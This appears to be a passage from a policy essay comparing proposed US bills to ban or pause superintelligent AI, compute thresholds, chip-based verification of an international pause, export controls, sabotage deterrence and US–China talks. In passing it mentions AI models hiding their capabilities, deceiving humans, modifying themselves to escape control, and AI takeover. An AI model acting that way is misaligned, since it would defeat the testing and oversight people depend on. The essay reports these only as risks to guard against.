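Between the announcement and the introduction, the sponsors changed the definition of what they wanted to ban. The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published on 3 September covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers only a system that "exceeds" them. S. 2938 has a definition of its own:

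| Text | Performance compared with humans | In how many fields | Other route or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban bill, 3 September summary | Match or exceed | A broad range | Also covers any system able to disempower humanity |
| Ban bill as introduced | Exceed | Most | Also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| S. 2938 | Match or exceed | Most | Must also work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself to escape control |

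The change makes a large difference to systems near human level. For example, a system might beat people in 30 of 100 fields of mental work, equal them in 60 and do worse in 10. It would be illegal under the September summary because it matches or exceeds people in 90 fields. The introduced bill would not ban it, because it exceeds them in only 30, unless it could also destroy or disempower humanity. In the terms used for containment, the sponsors moved the threshold for a ban from AGI to ASI.

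Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If AGI means a system that matches people at most mental tasks and Brockman was right, the first definition would have banned a product already on sale. Under the later definition, Astra would probably come under the pause but not the ban. However, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and such a system might also exceed people in most fields and so come under the ban.

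The sponsors may not have intended the broader definition. Their press release from the same day as the summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The narrower wording leaves a gap. A company could run a million copies of a system that was only as good as people in each field, and the copies together might do far more than any group of people could. Whether this exceeds human "performance" depends on whether speed and numbers count.

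The 3 September summary also covered a system that developers could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. The 23 September release omits this phrase. Without such a rule, a company could build a system just short of superintelligence and let its customers make the final changes.

Another part of the bill may be broader than the definition of ASI. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. Almost any modern chatbot can write a convincing lie, so banning systems that can deceive would ban much of today's AI, while requiring officials only to watch for that ability would have little immediate effect on those systems.

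The same vague wording can also do more harm in a criminal law than in one that directs testing. S. 2938 uses its definition to tell the Department of Energy what to assess, so an official who applied it too broadly would waste some time on tests. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, whether someone has committed a serious crime depends on a definition. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and "most domains" could be challenged on that ground. The new department could reduce the problem by naming the tests it would use.

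Trump has made the terms more confusing, because "super intelligence" in US government documents may now refer to an ordinary chatbot. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he told his administration in September to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

### Counting operations or measuring ability

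Legislators can define dangerous AI by how much computing power went into its training or by what it can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. Comparing these figures with the thresholds gives a clear answer in each case:

| Threshold | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
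|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act, pause in the Sanders–Casar bill) | Above, by a factor of 2 | Above, by a factor of 50 |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53, S. 2938) | Below, at one fifth of the threshold | Above, by a factor of 5 |

The estimates do not have to be very accurate to be useful. Grok 4 would remain above both thresholds even if its true figure were a quarter of the estimate. GPT-4 would fall below 10²⁵ if its true figure were less than half the estimate, but OpenAI would know the actual number.

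The calculation is also simple. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. A regulator could check the total from the number of chips and how long they ran.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a much weaker guide to how dangerous it is. GPT-4 is weak by the standards of 2026, yet the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would stop a company from developing another model of its size. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI has estimated that the amount language models need halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with 10²⁵ operations eight months later. A developer could match Grok 4 at the 10²⁶ threshold after about 19 months, and with 10²⁵ operations after less than four years.

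A threshold also doesn't measure what a model has learned. A small model trained mainly on the genetics of viruses might be much more dangerous than a large one trained to write advertisements.

Regulators can lower a threshold as methods improve, but it would then cover more harmless models too. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for a yearly adjustment. S. 2938 would be slower to change because the Secretary of Energy would have to propose a new definition and Congress would have to approve it, according to CongressDocket.

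Unlike a definition based on computing power, one based on ability covers dangerous models that took little computing power to train and excludes harmless ones, however large. But it is harder to apply. Someone has to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or a leading expert, which fields count, and how to rate a system that writes brilliant proofs but makes elementary mistakes, so two competent testers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

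A company that wanted to obey a ban on developing ASI might discover only after training a model that it had broken the law. A model might also hide what it can do, as Cohen and colleagues fear. The part of the ban that covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity is the most directly connected to danger, but it is also the hardest to test, because a full demonstration would cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

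Compute thresholds and tests of a model's abilities work better together. The EU AI Act uses training compute as a first filter. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. S. 2938 uses compute to decide which models the government must test, then looks for dangerous abilities. Combining the two methods makes regulators less likely to restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones, but only if the tests are good.

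### Lost benefits and competition with China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology, objects that holding AI back would also hold back its benefits. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has said he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

That is a good defence of the ban on ASI but a weaker defence of the pause. Many of the general-purpose models that a hospital or laboratory might want to adapt are above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and according to one account of the House bill, companies could not even fine-tune an advanced system. Sanders and Casar could reduce this problem by letting companies adapt existing models for particular uses, or by raising the threshold.

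The Trump administration's main objection is competition with China. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". According to InfoCom, he has also argued for lighter rules because China might catch up.

A large lead is as much a reason to be careful as to hurry, because the country in front can spend some of its time on safety. Amodei wants to widen America's lead over China for this reason. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft and copying. He expects the extra time to let American companies develop their models more carefully.

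This reply works better for a wait of 60 to 90 days than for a pause with no fixed end. A two-year pause by the United States alone would outlast the lead that Amodei thinks American companies have, so they could easily lose it. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against ASI, but the American pause would start at once and negotiations might take years. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

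AI company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill on data centres, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said earlier in 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements are easy to make while nobody expects others to slow down, but they suggest that the disagreement is partly about who stops first.

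The administration's argument is a weak objection to S. 2938. A developer could continue training while the government tested its models, and a delay of a few weeks before release would be unlikely to decide a contest with China. The government might also find weaknesses that a foreign power could exploit.

### Critics who find Amodei's outline too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would prevent AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", Common Dreams reports. The calculation above supports his criticism of the waiting period, the only rule with a number attached, since even 90 days would let a company build its next model faster than before. Amodei could answer that his fifth rule would stop development if safeguards fell behind, so Yoon might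 be wrong about the outline as a whole if Congress set strict limits under that rule.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not believe Anthropic will push for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei's outline would do nearly the opposite on both points.

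Anthropic's lobbying is good evidence about whether the five rules will become law with the company's help, though it is not evidence that the rules are bad. Amodei has promised to make them one of his top priorities. To find out whether the company will help, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more fundamental objection, that regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Approval based on weak tests might do more harm than running no tests if it made the public and other governments less careful.

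Westover and Sheffield's argument, like the computability proof, creates difficulties for a ban that depends on measuring ability. They have shown that a licensing system is only as good as its tests, unless it refuses a licence in doubtful cases. A rule that forbids deployment until the developer has proved safety, as in the Hawaii bill, avoids part of the problem because uncertainty then counts against release.

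Other people who worry about superintelligence think the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has also argued for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

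## Studies of whether an international pause could be checked and enforced

A pause agreed between the United States and China would last only if each could detect the other's cheating in time. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks they would not need to trust each other, provided each had enough confidence that the other was also constrained. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what inspectors could see and what a cheating country could hide. Most of their proposals rely on counting and controlling chips.

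### Why chips are the easiest thing to control

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and chips. People can move, and anyone can copy an algorithm onto a small drive, but someone has to manufacture, ship, house and cool every chip. The computing power needed for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so the largest projects have become harder to hide.

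Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 14.5 million days to do this. Finishing in 100 days would take about 145,000 such chips. With cooling, they would draw around 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes.

The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is on a similar scale. He compares hiding such a project to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of one painting. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with the others before the next step of training can start. Anyone violating a pause would therefore find it hard to scatter the chips among thousands of ordinary offices.

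Very few companies can make the chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A machine costs about $400 million, and *AI breakout time* points out that a sale that large is much easier to trace than one for $40,000. A country that wanted to make its own machines would first have to master the optics and lasers. Fithian thinks China has come closest to a complete domestic supply chain but is still far from having one.

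Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an agreement or switching off AI development. In a post about the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes banning developers from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. He limits speed as well as training because a system that is only as good as a person becomes far more powerful when run a thousand times faster. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the speed cap allows about 250,000 chips.

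Under the scheme, a standards body would first define how to count operations, and developers of large models would report their totals. Governments would then write the caps into law, starting in the countries with the leading companies, and extend them by international agreement. Chipmakers would build some of the enforcement into the hardware. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its digital licence.

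*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a regulator could withhold the licence if someone diverted a chip to an unauthorised country. It expresses more doubt about limiting connections between chips. One proposal would restrict chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second when communicating outside an approved group, but nobody yet makes chips with such a limit. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but if the method works for much larger ones, limiting connection speeds will offer little protection.

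Aguirre's training cap is also high. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used only half of the computing power the cap allows. The cap would stop developers from using much more than they do now, but they could keep improving their models in other ways.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, set much lower limits in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that would enforce it as follows:

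1. Members find every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, and move the chips to declared sites. Inspectors also monitor chip production, so that no new chips disappear.
2. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to improve an existing one.
3. Developers must declare training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them.
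4. Inspectors check that the chips at declared sites do only permitted work, such as running existing models.
5. Members prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
6. If a country breaks the rules, or stays outside the coalition and builds dangerous AI, members can respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and military force as a last resort.

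The training limit is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Companies could keep selling the models they have, but nobody could use today's methods to train another model as large as GPT-4. The limit on unregistered clusters suits the training limit, because sixteen chips running without a break would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

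The ban on research would be much harder to check than the limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers several methods. Inspectors could read the code and data for each permitted training run to see whether developers were using new techniques. They could also use software to screen everything people ask AI models to do, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. But neither method works on chips that inspectors don't know about. A model needs relatively few chips to run, so screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Screening would also be far more intrusive than counting chips.

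### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a pause that would rely more on chip design. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that their "hardwired pause" could last a decade or more.

The idea depends on a difference between training and inference. In both, a chip runs the model, but in training it must also calculate how to change each weight and store the new weights. Manufacturers can therefore make a chip that runs a model well but is of little practical use for training. At the extreme, they could etch the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits. Chinese researchers, some of them at the chipmaker Cambricon, proposed such a design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing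 Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), though their purpose was to save energy.

Under the plan, governments would first register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was using them to train frontier models. Factories would switch to making inference-only chips, and owners would retire the old chips as the new ones came into use. A country that later decided to cheat would have to obtain different hardware, which is much slower than changing software. Some training-capable chips could remain at internationally governed sites for declared scientific research.

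Eichengreen and colleagues argue that this would preserve much of the economic benefit of AI. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want one that will be out of date when the next model appears. A pause would remove that disadvantage.

The hardwired pause is weakest at the beginning, when training-capable chips would still be widespread. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for checking how these chips are being used are still being developed. Until owners had retired most of the chips, the plan would need much the same inspections as the MIRI draft.

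Inference-only chips could also help a developer cheat. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing power goes into generating attempts at a task, which is inference. A developer could generate the attempts on permitted chips and use a small number of hidden chips to train the model on them. Etching the weights into the permitted chips would hinder this, because the model making the attempts could not improve. But an owner who discovered a dangerous fault in an etched model could not correct it by retraining, and would have to filter the model's outputs or replace the chips.

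In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that a pause may not last unless there is a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. They add that the companies whose models were approved could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

### How better algorithms would weaken a pause

All three designs become harder to enforce as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests on one scale, suggests a gain closer to six times a year. Aaron Scher of MIRI suggested a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

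The table starts from the 145,000 chips that could train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days and shows how many a developer would need later. The two slowest rates illustrate what a pause might achieve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain | Chips after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 100,000 | 58,000 | 23,000 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 64,000 | 19,000 | 2,500 |
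| 3 times | 2.1 years | 16,000 | 600 | 2 or 3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4,000 | 19 | Less than 1 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 40 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

No method can keep improving at these rates forever, so the figures in the lower right of the table shouldn't be taken literally. But even if algorithms improve threefold a year, 600 chips would be enough after five years. They would use less than a megawatt and fit in an ordinary building, where inspectors would be very unlikely to find them. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if it also slows algorithmic improvement to about 1.5 times a year or less. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a pause depends on the pace of these gains.

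A pause would probably slow these improvements considerably. Researchers discover many of them by experimenting in large training runs, and companies would have less reason to pay for this work if they could not use the results. Scher's figure also measures how quickly developers catch up with a leader. They can learn from the leader's publications and train on its model's outputs, but during a pause they would have no new leader to copy.

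However, small experiments would remain possible under Aguirre's caps and perhaps under a hardwired pause. AI models could also keep doing research on permitted inference chips. Holliday told Nautilus that such chips would prevent a model from training its successor. That is true of the chips themselves, but a model running on them could still find a better algorithm for someone to use elsewhere. Nobody has observed a pause, so any estimate of how much it would slow progress is a guess. The MIRI researchers have a good reason to want to restrict research as well as chips, even though inspectors would find the research limits the hardest part of the draft to verify.

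A lower compute threshold stays effective for longer as training methods improve. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. Aguirre's cap is a tenth of that, so if methods became three times more efficient each year, a developer could build the system legally after 2.1 years. The MIRI limit is 10,000 times lower than the assumed danger level, so this would take 8.4 years. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the periods would be 1.3 and 5.1 years. *AI breakout time* makes the same point about cheating, since a country that starts closer to the dangerous level needs less time to reach it. However, a lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

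### Hidden chips and the time left to respond

A cheater could use chips that inspectors never counted. Fithian thinks a census would find the vast majority, because AI chips are expensive and companies create records when they buy them or deduct their cost from taxes. This argument is convincing for companies that want to obey the law, but a government that intended to cheat could falsify the records, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind civilian work.

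Even if inspectors found 99% of the world's chips, the rest could be enough to train an advanced model. If there were 20 million chips in total, a country that had all 200,000 of the missing ones could train a model like Grok 4 in 72 days. It would still need a large building, hundreds of megawatts and a staff who kept quiet, so satellites, electricity records and informants might reveal the site. The danger grows over time, because a tenth or a hundredth of the missing chips would eventually be enough.

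Inspectors only need to catch a cheating country in time for others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this test to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for a five-year verified pause. Under Plan A, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train only in audited clusters. The paper finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheating country would need to gain a decisive advantage is at least as long as the time in which the other side could still act.

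That time can shrink even if both sides comply. A country with a million chips that secretly diverted 5% of them would need 289 days to train a model like Grok 4. If its stock had grown to four million during the pause, diverting the same 5% would let it finish in only 72 days. An agreement that stops training but lets countries keep buying training-capable chips therefore becomes more fragile every year. The hardwired pause would avoid much of this problem by replacing those chips.

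### What export controls have shown

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. Its export controls are the closest thing to a practical test of chip restrictions, and chips have still reached China in several ways.

Chipmakers designed products to fit US export rules. The first rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The US government tightened the rules a year after introducing them, and Nvidia then produced the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but good at inference. The H20 is an unintended precedent for the hardwired pause because it shows that a manufacturer can favour inference over training. However, someone with enough H20s could still train a model, so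 an inference-only chip would have to be much more restrictive.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand other chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is almost as many as in the calculation for Grok 4, although the smuggled chips went to many different buyers. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad. The US government addressed such rentals in a rule in November 2026, four years after the first controls.

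The repairs show that governments can close gaps once they know about them, but someone cheating on a treaty might need only one gap for a few months. Governments also reverse their own restrictions. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could reduce this ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7.

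Those estimates suggest that the controls had a large effect despite the leaks. But enforcing a pause is much harder than slowing a rival, which export controls can do even if thousands of chips get through. The controls also have side effects that a pause could share. An article in Lawfare argues that countries denied American AI turn to Chinese and open models, citing Singapore, whose national model now builds on the Chinese model Qwen.

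A treaty would have some advantages over the export controls. China has had strong reasons to evade rules meant to hold it back, but a treaty would give it a reason to help catch smugglers, whose customers might be its rivals. Inspectors could also visit Chinese data centres, which American customs officers cannot do.

### A surge when the pause ends

A pause might make later AI progress more sudden. If training stops for five years while companies double their number of chips every year and improve their algorithms by 1.5 times a year, they will end up with 32 times as many chips, each achieving 7.6 times as much, for a combined 243-fold increase. The difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 4 was far smaller, at 25-fold. A developer could use the whole increase in its first new model, and researchers would have no experience of the systems in between.

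*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that people would see the jump coming and might be afraid to end the pause. The jump would grow the longer they waited, so a temporary pause could become indefinite without anyone choosing it. This is a serious problem for those who support a pause because they expect it to end, though it may not be an objection for those who want a ban.

The size of the surge depends on what the pause stops. In the same example, a hardwired pause would leave only the 7.6-fold gain from algorithms, and developers would need time to make new training-capable chips. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Supporters of these designs can fairly answer that the objection applies mainly to a pause that freezes only training.

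Governments could also lift a pause in stages, for example by raising a compute cap threefold each year as long as new models passed safety tests. But every country would have an incentive to move to the next stage early, so inspections would have to continue for years after the pause officially ended.

### Countries that refuse

Inspections can help only if the leading countries accept them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates whether states would tolerate monitoring from whether a pause could be verified. This distinction is right because the most reliable inspections are also the most intrusive. An inspector who can tell exactly what a chip is doing might also learn about weapons research or a company's trade secrets.

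The hardwired pause does not solve this problem. Holliday says the working paper considers only cases where the United States and China both want to pause if they can be sure the other is doing so. He thinks the US could pause alone for a while to interest China, but the full ten years would require both countries. Fithian thinks other countries could greatly slow a superpower that refused to pause by cutting off its supplies, but would find it much harder to impose a complete pause.

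Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the US unilaterally stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years longer than that lead, so international coordination will probably be necessary. His plan limits how much the US would lose if negotiations failed, but the pause would show seriousness only to the extent that China believed it was real, so China would need some way to check that too.

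Smaller countries are less of a problem while the supply of chips is so concentrated. But if training became cheap enough, a pause would need the cooperation of dozens of governments, and one refusal could defeat it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta, proposed that rival countries could restrain one another without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries would have no reason to seek dominance by building superintelligence, because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and could go as far as bombing the data centre.

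They argue that this situation largely exists already, because data centres are large and vulnerable and a threatened state would not wait to be dominated. To make it more stable, they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and be open enough with one another to avoid mistaken attacks.

Deterrence by sabotage has the great advantage of requiring no agreement or trust. But a country must still detect the project in time. Hidden chips make that difficult, as they do under a treaty, and the country would not have a treaty's inspectors to help. It must also decide what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon, whereas AI improves gradually. If the threshold is vague, a government may attack too early or wait too long.

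Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer could copy its model's weights to another site and restart training after a cyberattack, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Bombing data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of attack also gives every country a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

Sabotage is more plausible as the last step in enforcing a treaty, as in the MIRI draft. The treaty would define the violation, inspectors would provide evidence, and sanctions would give the violator a chance to stop before any sabotage. Sabotage could still lead to war, but a government would be less likely to start one over a misunderstanding.

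### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China have started with much less than a pause. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments agreed to hold the next exchange by November. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may train or give either a way to check on the other.

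Trager (2026), who works on international governance at Oxford, says that mutual distrust has overshadowed the talks. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that he sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes that governments create an international body to set safety standards, which he thinks they could do within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, rather than inspecting banks itself, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks often stop doing business in countries on its blacklist, since a mistake could cost them billions in fines. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have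 committed themselves to its standards.

The AI body would work in much the same way. Members could agree to require outside safety tests of their companies' models, ban models that pose serious biological risks, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a means of stopping it. They would trade AI technology only with countries that met these standards. The Netherlands could refuse to export lithography machines to countries that fell short, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Companies that supply computing power would provide data to help monitor compliance.

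This avoids the hardest part of a treaty, because anyone can read a country's laws without entering its data centres. But a country can pass a good law and fail to enforce it, or it might tell its regulators to ignore a military project. The data from computing companies would help more with poor enforcement than with military exemptions.

The threat of exclusion would also work best against the countries that contribute least to the danger. A small state needs foreign chips, but members would be reluctant to blacklist the United States, whose companies design most of them. The Financial Action Task Force has had similar trouble with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it. Trager expects both the United States and China to join if their trading partners do. If he is right, the body could make strict regulation more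 uniform and build the habits of cooperation a later pause would need.

*Look to the Skies* recommends learning from aviation, whose international rules have adapted to new aircraft for decades without holding the industry back. It lists many proposals made at the UN General Assembly in September, including Türkiye's for a UN convention and Germany and Singapore's for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Few of these would slow frontier training, but a shared system for reporting incidents would give governments better evidence for deciding whether to slow it.

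An earlier step would be for companies to disclose how they use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want each company to report regularly and independent auditors to verify the reports. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% on other research, which includes safety. It could move chips from the first use to the others without leaving them idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year, which they admit is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

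Such audits would not bind China, and a company might disguise capabilities research as safety work. But they would give auditors practice at finding out what thousands of chips are being used for, which any of the stricter agreements would require.
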